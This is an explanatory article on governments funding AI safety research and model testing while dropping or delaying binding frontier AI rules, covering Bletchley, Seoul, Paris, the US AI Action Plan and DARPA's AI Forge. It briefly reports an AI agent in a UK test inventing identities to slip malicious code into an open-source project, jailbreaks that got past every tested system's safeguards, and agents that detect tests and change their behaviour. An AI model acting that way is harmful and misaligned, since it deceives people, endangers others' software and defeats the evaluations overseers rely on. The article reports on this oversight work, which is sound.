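# Government funding for AI safety research in place of binding rules on frontier AI

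## Research funding, model testing and binding rules

A government worried about advanced AI can fund research into making it safe, pass laws requiring the companies that build it to take precautions, or do both. Since 2025 several governments have promised money for safety research, model testing or public safety institutes while dropping, delaying or blocking binding rules on frontier AI companies. The main examples are the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Critics tend to describe this as substituting research money for law. But a government may also fund research because it plans to legislate later and doesn't yet know what the law should require, and the two policies can look identical from the outside for years.

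### Frontier AI and binding rules

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. The common wording comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to count models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under that definition, a model can stop being frontier AI as better ones appear. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined a frontier model as one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested that regulators might begin with models trained with more than some very large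 amount of computing power.

A binding rule here means a legal duty on developers that an authority can enforce with penalties or orders. A broad principle (frontier systems should be safe and secure) is binding if a statute imposes it, and so is a specific requirement (developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol). A company's own promise is not binding, however precise its terms. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of rule and recommends that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, because many safety practices are still immature and regulators know less than the companies do.

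Anderljung and colleagues list what a regulatory regime would need: a process for setting safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing (registration, reporting, protection for whistleblowers), and a way to make developers comply. They judge that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though authorship did not commit any of them to every claim.

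### What the research money buys

Over four days in July 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) ran 122 cybersecurity tests on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried and failed to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, making up online identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most the models could do, so the results don't directly apply to ordinary use.

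That exercise was an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Governments also fund three kinds of research that aim to explain or change what an evaluation finds.

Alignment researchers try to make a system act as its developers and users intend. Here, that would mean an agent that completes its cybersecurity task and leaves strangers' software alone. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. They might search for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model is inventing a false identity, so that a monitor could stop the agent before it sends the message.

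A robust system keeps behaving properly when somebody tries to break it. The standard example of such an attack is the jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. AISI's testers look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* reports that, according to the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the testers once needed only minutes to find one but later needed much longer. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

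### Bletchley, Seoul and the first safety institutes

Public bodies that do this work are recent. In November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting declaration, which China and the United States both joined, imposed no legal duties. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances and legal systems.

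On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met without China, joined by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release, and the governments said they planned to invest in public testing capacity and safety research. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, pointed out that until then only the companies had tested their own models. "That must change," Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, and he announced that Britain and the United States would each set up a safety institute.

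The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British body three jobs: evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Ministers had a practical case for a public laboratory, because most evaluations took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results, and some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also made clear that the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions.

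At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed up to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds for severe risks that the company would consider intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model came near them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold.

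That commitment is strict as written, and many signatories have published the frameworks it calls for. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The commitments were expressly voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

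### Testing by consent and testing by law

In April 2024, within six months of the Bletchley agreement on testing, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the British institute before releasing them, according to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter. Only Google DeepMind had done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

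Access improved after that. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024. In July 2026 a British minister told Parliament that the institute was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Google, the company with the best record in 2024, came under attack the following year. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without key safety information, and that 60 British lawmakers accused it in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. TIME confirmed that AISI had not received the model before deployment, according to the forum post *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, but a company spokesperson said that Google DeepMind did share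 it with the institute. The lawmakers had few options beyond the letter because there was no legal duty they could cite.

How much a tester gets to see also depends on the company's goodwill. In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, complained that the UK's AI Safety Institute could usually only send prompts to a model through an API (the interface that lets outside software query it) and could not examine the training data. It also warned that a company might submit one version for testing and release another.

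In the United States, however, voluntary agreements have given the government much closer access to models than a few prompts through an API. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A company may well be more open with a technical partner than with an inspector who can fine it. But after an evaluation, CAISI could only hope for what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

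In the European Union the company's consent matters less. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The office can bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through APIs or other technical means. A company that refuses access faces fines. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office may evaluate a model if the information the company has supplied is insufficient, or if the office's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk.

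A government can have compulsory access to AI models without the power to block their release. A medicines regulator can both demand trial data and keep a drug off the market, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted British authorities to have both powers over AI models. It argued that without the power to block release, testing resembles a drug trial in which the manufacturer sets the standard and nobody can refuse approval. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the institute renewed its call for a regulator with such powers in July 2026. A month later, British testing was still voluntary, and the minister responsible would not rule out legislation.

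### Substitute, complement or precursor

Research funding can be a substitute for a binding rule, a complement to it, or a precursor to it. It is a substitute if people can point to the funding in place of the rule, making the rule less likely to be adopted. It is a complement if it makes a rule work better, and a precursor if it helps prepare a later rule.

Binding rules and research complement each other, and Schuett and colleagues advise governments to impose duties on developers while urgently building up the regulator's expertise. A law that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities achieves little if nobody knows how to run the test, or if the regulator can't tell a good result from a bad one. A legal right of access also helps research by giving public scientists models they might otherwise never see.

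The British government wrote in 2023 that its first institute would begin by studying the capabilities and risks of advanced systems, and that this understanding would then inform regulation. Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that governments outside the EU and China had so far chosen not to make binding rules for advanced AI, and that several had set up safety institutes instead. The two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether governments would have made binding rules without the institutes and whether they would make them later, and in May 2024 neither side could show the answer. If no rules followed, the British institute would look much like a substitute for them, even if the ministers who set it up had sincerely intended it as a precursor.

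A government that funds research and passes no law has not necessarily substituted one for the other. Perhaps nobody had drafted a law, a bill ran out of time before an election, or ministers gave it up under pressure from companies or a foreign government and would have done so with or without a research budget. In these cases, neither the funding nor the lack of a law explains the other. But funding may also substitute for a law without officials ever mentioning a trade, since a well-funded institute may make it easier for them to put off a bill year after year.

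To claim that a trade took place, one needs evidence on five points, and the same questions apply to every country:

1. What rule was on the table? A bill with duties and penalties is strong evidence that there was something to give up. A line in a manifesto is weaker, and a general wish for "guardrails" is hardly evidence at all.
2. What money did the government offer? The amount matters, and so do the period it covers, who receives it and whether it is new. Funding for AI in general, such as a supercomputer for industry and universities, is not funding for safety research.
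3. Did officials link the two? They might say outright that research makes a law unnecessary, or write a single bill that pays for federal testing and limits what states may regulate. If all there is to go on is that the announcements came close together, the case for a trade is thin.
4. Did the money arrive? In the US Congress permission to spend (authorisation) is separate from the later act that provides the funds (appropriation), so a programme can exist in law and have nothing to spend. Elsewhere, too, a ministry can announce a sum and pay it out slowly or not at all.
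5. What followed? The rule may have come back later, perhaps drawing on what the research had found, or it may have disappeared. Companies may have gone on cooperating with the testers, or stopped once the prospect of a law had faded.

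## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France, which organised it with India, dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, and the American vice president, JD Vance, used his speech to attack regulation. The large sums that governments announced at the summit were for building AI. The governments did not offer safety research in place of rules, and both safety research and the case for rules lost standing.

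### From Bletchley's text to the Paris text

Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the Paris summit with the first one, at Bletchley, in CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, most of them with advanced AI industries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, where the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. Axios also described a "wider lens" in Paris that took in climate, income inequality and bias, whereas the first two summits had dealt largely with existential risk (the danger that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects).

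The declarations differ in the same way. At Bletchley, according to the UK government text, the signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They said frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring safety, including through testing, and resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety.

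None of that is in the Paris declaration. The copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities, and only one mentions safety, in a string of adjectives, "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The signatories also agree that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise more work on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. The word "safety" appears four times, so Caroli went a little too far in writing that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. But the declaration does not describe what a dangerous frontier model might do or specify who ought to test one.

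The declaration's signatories announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. None of these new projects concerned frontier risk. The closest commitment was to an independent scientific panel on AI, which UN members had already agreed to create in the Global Digital Compact.

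The Paris signatories gave up a shared description of the danger and a joint promise to study it. Bletchley had not created any legal duties for them to give up.

### Who signed, and who refused

The Canadian copy lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. (Other counts differ slightly; CSIS has 61.) China, India and France signed. Six of the 29 original signatories at Bletchley are missing from the Canadian list. Nearly all the attention went to the United Kingdom and the United States, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also absent.

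The British and American objections had little in common. A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, and Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal risked undercutting Britain's reputation on safe AI, while UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed it as a way to stay close to American partners.

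According to Caroli, the US government reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral action and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British said they wanted more about security. Neither reason amounts to a preference for research over law.

### Vance's case against regulation

Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that AI could bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, but that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" by deterring people from taking the necessary risks (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025).

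Vance then said that the companies asking for safety rules are very often those that already dominate the market, and that when one of them does so, governments should check whether the public or the company stands to gain. He argued that compliance costs hurt small firms most. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, he said, they either pay endless legal bills or risk massive fines, and some businesses block European users instead. As evidence for the American approach, he cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, with over half of it likely to go to the United States.

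The worry about incumbents is serious, because a large company can absorb legal costs that would sink a start-up. It applies less well to frontier AI, where legislators can write rules that cover only the few companies involved. The big developers in Paris also didn't all ask for regulation. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), the Associated Press's report, describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissing the need for further restrictions in Europe. The investment figure proves little either, because the American advantages Vance had just listed, in chip design and algorithms, would attract money under many different legal regimes.

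Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, made a similar case about Europe. Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) reports that he thought the EU's regulatory model had held back growth and investment in its AI industry, and that he hoped the speech would encourage Europeans to "race alongside us".

Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse. Near the end he conceded that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but said that "focus matters". He did not offer safety research as a better way to deal with the risks, and his speech included no programme or budget for it.

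Vance also warned other governments, saying that the administration was troubled by reports that some of them were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America would not accept it. If an allied government later dropped or delayed a bill because it feared a quarrel with Washington, it might have done so even if it had spent nothing on research.

### Macron's defence of rules

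The French president, Emmanuel Macron, publicly disagreed with Vance. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he told the summit, according to the BBC. He called for global rules and presented Europe as a "third way" that would regulate AI without stifling it or leaving Europeans dependent on the United States or China.

He also promised to relax some requirements. "We will simplify," he said, according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*, adding that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". He wanted data centres and permission to bring products to market to be handled like the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, which French authorities sped up with special, simplified regulations after the fire. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took much the same position; Adamson and Madhani quote her as saying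 that AI "has to be safe" and that Europe would cut red tape.

The two leaders did not contradict themselves by making these promises, since a government can speed up planning for a data centre and still require the company using it to test its models. But little of Macron's defence concerned frontier risk. CSIS notes that he described a European model for AI that would protect intellectual property, creativity and children, and left out safety and fundamental rights, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020. The EU's binding rules for AI were already law, so Macron had no new frontier bill to defend and was arguing about how to apply and simplify the existing rules.

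### What the money was for

The largest French announcement was €109 billion (nearly $113 billion) for AI in France, almost none of which resembles a research budget. Voice of America (VOA, 2025) describes the sum as private-sector money, and CSIS as commitments to invest over the next few years. Macron could take credit for attracting the money, but the companies would decide whether and how to spend it.

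Von der Leyen announced a larger sum, €200 billion, under the name InvestAI. More than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion through the private AI Champions initiative, and the Commission proposed to add €50 billion. Of the total, €20 billion was for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing advanced models. Safety researchers might eventually get to use these centres, but the leaders presented them as a means of competing in AI.

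Current AI, a public-private partnership to support large projects for the public good, launched at the summit. Analysts quoted by the Associated Press saw it as a possible counterweight to the dominance of private companies. The summit's declaration also planned a public-interest AI platform and incubator covering data, computing power, talent, financing, transparency and audit. Some of this work could have helped safety researchers, since audits overlap with evaluation. But the stated aims were to reduce digital divides and support digital public goods, and nobody described the platform as a programme for testing or aligning frontier models.

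No comparable announcement set aside money for safety research. Context's *AI summit* (2025) reported that leaders had committed to cut regulation and to invest. Officials openly linked money to deregulation, but the money was for industry. There is therefore no reason to call it a substitute for safety rules, since building data centres does not serve the same purpose.

### Safety research in the hotels

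A week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, published the first *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI capabilities and risks with over a hundred contributors. Governments had asked for this kind of shared scientific understanding at Bletchley. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says the summit's organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room and "excised" risk rather than merely deprioritising it. Researchers and companies presented work on security threats and safety frameworks at sessions they had hurriedly organised themselves in hotels around Paris.

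CSIS reports that about 100 side events took place over ten days, some of them organised by the French government, and that several dealt with the loss of human control over advanced AI. But none of the companies that had produced safety frameworks after the Seoul summit presented them on the main stage, where they preferred to promote new products.

AI safety research was active, but heads of government were no longer paying attention to it. Days after the summit, Britain removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. If ministers in Paris had wanted research to replace law, they could have made the case using a newly published scientific report and the many specialists in the city, but they made very little use of either.

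### Was the earlier agenda too narrow?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published. He asked for "greater focus and urgency" on three subjects: keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the economic changes it would bring. He thought that AI might make an enormous jump in capability by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, so losing a year was serious. His complaint was about more than safety, and Vance would have agreed with him on the first subject.

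The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, went further and urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered extremely vague and unambitious. Caroli reports that many other civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed, because frontier models had become much more capable since then and leaders were talking about going faster.

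Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, objected to Vance's speech for a different reason. In Nextgov's report, she argues that AI needs basic safeguards and accountability when organisations use it to decide who gets a job, a loan or a government service. The harms from such decisions don't depend on a future model escaping human control, so a summit devoted entirely to frontier risk could easily neglect them.

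The French organisers defended their wider agenda on similar grounds. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* says that they consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and that people around the world told them they didn't want to be passive consumers of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. The organisers promised to move the discussion "from science fiction to reality" and to show 50 projects serving the public interest. There was a case for the wider agenda, since governments that were unlikely to host a frontier developer still had reasons to care about access, jobs and energy, and Bletchley had invited relatively few of them.

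The organisers wanted to add neglected subjects to the discussion, but the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the change because it wanted safety to get less attention. Michael Richards, its senior director for technology policy, praised Vance for a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue (Richards, 2025).

The organisers' argument justifies a broader summit, but it doesn't explain why the frontier material was dropped. The Bletchley signatories had already mentioned human rights, fairness, bias and privacy in the same document as catastrophic harm, and the Paris text could have covered both too. The size of the meeting may be part of the reason, since CSIS points out that having so many countries present made agreement much harder, and a short, general text is easier to sign.

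### New Delhi, February 2026

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, so that governments could concentrate on the UN's work and the Global Partnership on AI, an existing intergovernmental forum. India still hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its title, like that of the Paris summit, did not include the word "safety".

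Safety research did return there in one form, when the British government announced money for alignment research. This fit the idea of research in place of rules more closely than anything offered in Paris, because the money was for safety and Britain still had no frontier AI law. But a research fund places no duty on developers. Any such duty still had to come from national legislators or the EU.

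## The US AI Action Plan and what the government delivered

Five months after Vance's speech in Paris, the Trump administration set out its own AI policy in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommends that federal agencies remove rules that slow AI down, and it calls for research into how AI models work, how to keep them under control and how to test them. By November 2026 the agencies had started much of this work, mostly on a small scale. But CAISI, the office with the largest role in the testing, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

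### The rules the plan would remove

The administration had dropped one federal rule six months before it promised the research. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's order on AI from October 2023. Biden had used it to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Three officials signed the Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They did not discuss the reporting duty. They objected that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a reason unrelated to research.

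Under the plan's broadest deregulatory instruction, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, is to work with every federal agency to find whatever unnecessarily hinders the development or use of AI, and then revise or repeal it. This includes regulations, guidance documents, memoranda and agreements between agencies. The White House science office is to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder them.

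The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is to review every investigation it opened under Biden to ensure that none relies on a theory of liability that would unduly burden AI innovation. It is also to review its final orders, settlements and injunctions and, where appropriate, try to change or cancel any that unduly burden it. This may be the most valuable item in the section for companies, because courts can enforce FTC orders.

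A state's AI laws could also cost it federal money. OMB is to see that agencies "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funds, and that they limit the funds if the state's rules might make the spending less effective. The Federal Communications Commission is to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its own duties. Yet the three officials also wrote that Washington should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. They defined neither a prudent law nor a burdensome one, so a legislature weighing a frontier AI bill could not tell how much it stood to lose. (Trump returned to state laws in an order of December 2025.)

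This is the only place where the plan openly connects money and law. The administration threatened to withhold funds from states that legislate, rather than offering them safety research as a reason not to, which is the trade critics describe.

The AI Action Plan places no safety duties on frontier developers. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery called the plan's goals nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to government in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan*.

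The AI Action Plan did recommend enforceable requirements in other areas. It said that any institution with federal research funding should have to buy made-to-order genetic material from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommended that the government buy language models only from developers who make sure that their systems are objective and free of ideological bias. For companies whose models might help somebody design a dangerous pathogen, however, it recommended testing "in partnership" rather than an enforceable requirement.

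### The research the plan promises

The AI Action Plan gives a mainly military reason for funding safety research. It says that technologists often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so the model's behaviour is hard to predict, which makes it hard to use in defence or other work where lives are at stake. Research breakthroughs, according to the plan, would let the United States use AI more fully in national security. The plan does not argue that the research would make a law unnecessary.

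The AI Action Plan recommended three actions on interpretability, control (techniques that keep a system doing what its operators intend and let them correct it) and robustness against deliberate attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, was to lead a technology programme on these subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science. The White House science office was to give them priority in a forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending. The departments of defence, energy and homeland security were to organise a hackathon with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, where academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security vulnerabilities.

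A second group of promises concerned evaluation:

- NIST, the federal standards institute to which CAISI belongs, was to publish guidelines so that agencies could evaluate AI for their own purposes and check that it complied with existing law.
- NIST, the Department of Energy, NSF and other science agencies were to develop the science of measuring AI.
- CAISI was to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods.
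- The Department of Energy and NSF were to invest in testbeds for trying out AI in realistic settings, such as farming and health care.
- The Department of Commerce was to convene a consortium on measurement techniques through NIST.

The officials added that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Research would then complement only laws that already exist.

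The plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The officials reasoned that because America leads in AI, its adversaries will soon have models with the same dangers as American ones. The plan also calls for CAISI to examine foreign models for backdoors and for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers.

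The plan attaches no sum of money to any of these promises, and the twice-yearly meetings are the only item with a timetable. It does not even authorise funding. An agency told to "invest" would have to find the money in its existing budget or persuade Congress to provide more.

Several policy institutes were still pleased. The Federation of American Scientists, which had pushed for federal interpretability research, called the research agenda ambitious and far-reaching and noted that some proposals resembled its own. It had also wanted the government to favour interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes uses, which would have given companies a commercial reason to build them.

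Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns for AI safeguards, considered the call for major investment in interpretability, control and robustness central to the plan. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* credited the administration with forward-thinking policies that would increase oversight, and placed many of them within an emerging bipartisan consensus. But it warned that restricting funds to states with "onerous" AI laws could deepen partisan divisions and alienate Republicans who value state autonomy.

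The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank that liked the plan's cuts to red tape, had a more surprising reservation. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published five days after the government's plan, identified high-stakes gaps where the risks might require "more proactive federal involvement". Interpretability was first on the list, even though the government's plan devotes a section to it.

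### AI Forge

DARPA started the promised programme, which is called AI Forge. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's guide for university researchers, quotes the plan's sentence promising the programme in a footnote. In January 2026, DARPA and its partners brought eight frontier AI companies together with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies to agree on the research problems. DARPA published the guide in June.

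DARPA makes a familiar science-policy argument for public funding. Military users need systems that work in life-or-death conditions and meet strict certification standards, but companies leave the research "underfunded and under-explored" because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Universities can fill the gap. However, a company that sees no profit in doing the research may also see none in adopting the results, particularly if they make a product slower or delay its release. DARPA hopes that early public work will lower the risk enough for companies to invest.

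The guide lists five challenges under interpretability. Many current methods only show that some internal feature mattered to an output. DARPA wants testable causal claims about which internal mechanism produces a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Another challenge is to trace the cause of failures that emerge only after a long series of interactions, when investigators can't see inside the model. A third is to automate explanation, since experts can't interpret every system by hand. DARPA warns that an automated explainer may produce fluent accounts that don't match what the model did, and lead people to trust it too much.

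On control, DARPA asks for models that can detect the limits of their own competence and pause for human input when the stakes are high. It also wants better sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run AI agents, designed on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. Having a monitor approve every action in advance makes a system too slow to use, so DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing a sample of the rest. If an agent starts to misbehave, operators might override its instructions or take away its tools while it is running.

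DARPA also wants evaluations that predict how an agent will perform in real use. Today's static benchmarks often fail to do this, partly because a capable agent can detect that it is being tested and change its behavior.

Civilians face much the same problems, since an agent that leaves its assigned task and attacks a stranger's software is dangerous whether a soldier or a software company runs it. DARPA also expects the work to guide the wider AI community, and participants are to release their results under permissive open-source licences. Developers could therefore use any successful technique but would not be required to.

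GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform, describes how universities get the money in *About AI Forge*, on its website. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum. Each university may submit one five-page proposal on one challenge per cycle. A governing council picks the best for a "Pitch Day", and the winning teams receive twelve-month awards. The first cycle capped each award at $1.5 million, which covered labour and overhead but not computing. New calls are due about every six months.

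DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it first asked universities what they could contribute. The forum's website later showed 129 participating institutions, including MIT, Berkeley and the military academy at West Point. After the first call for proposals, the site still showed no active projects or published outcomes, but DARPA and its partners had moved on to a second set of challenges. According to GovSignals, these include controlling AI systems that do research and development by themselves.

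The clearest figure for the money is in a science policy release that Newsroom America dates to 8 October 2026. In it, the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department, listed "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the areas of joint interest in a new agreement with NSF. The department did not specify which of the two would pay or over how many years, though for a network of automated laboratories in the same release it gave the amount ($200 million), the paying department and a starting year. The agreement also makes cooperation subject to each side's "available resources". At the first cycle's cap, $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects, excluding administrative costs.

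AI Forge is a small programme compared with the computing projects the administration was pursuing at the same time. The Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for AI computing in fiscal 2027, more than 700 times AI Forge's $40 million, and an official described the request as aligned with the Action Plan (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). NSF announced $100 million for regional computing hubs intended to serve scientists in every field.

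NSF's limited capacity is another constraint. It lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, and Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects the foundation to be "priced out" of the most advanced computing. Academics who want to study frontier models will therefore depend on others for access. AI Forge offers both models and computing power, which may matter more to them than the salaries.

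The companies also benefit from joining. DARPA tells them they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems. Researchers need the companies' cooperation because nobody else has the models. But if a regulator ever adopts these verification tools, the companies it regulates will have helped design them.

In February 2026, DARPA launched CLARA, a separate programme on high-assurance AI (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). It aims to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that developers can build systems with strong guarantees from the start.

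### Progress on testing

The government moved faster on evaluation than on research grants, because CAISI already existed and already had agreements with companies. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The two sides had renegotiated earlier partnerships to match the Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions. Evaluators can test models before and after release, work in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies.

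In July, NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Exclusive data is useful because a model's training data may include the questions from a public test.

The table matches four of the plan's promises with what agencies had done about them by early November 2026.

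| Promise in the Action Plan | Who was to act | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Programme on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | AI Forge opened to universities in 2026; the Department of War gave a figure of $40 million |
| Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | CAISI began work on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, in March 2026 (Edwards) |
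| A science of measuring AI | NIST, Department of Energy, NSF and others | NIST unveiled its evaluation platform in July 2026 (Kelley); CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined started developing ways to test models while keeping data confidential (Edwards) |
| National security evaluations of frontier models | CAISI, with developers and other agencies | CAISI finished more than 40 by May 2026 (Edwards), but Congress was asking by August why it had stopped publishing results (ABC News) |

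### CAISI's money, directors and silence

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, seven weeks before the Action Plan. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as saying that regulations had long served as censorship "under the guise of national security" and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had in fact worked with companies by voluntary agreement, and it continued to do so under its new name, with more emphasis on foreign models and on opposing what the administration saw as overregulation abroad.

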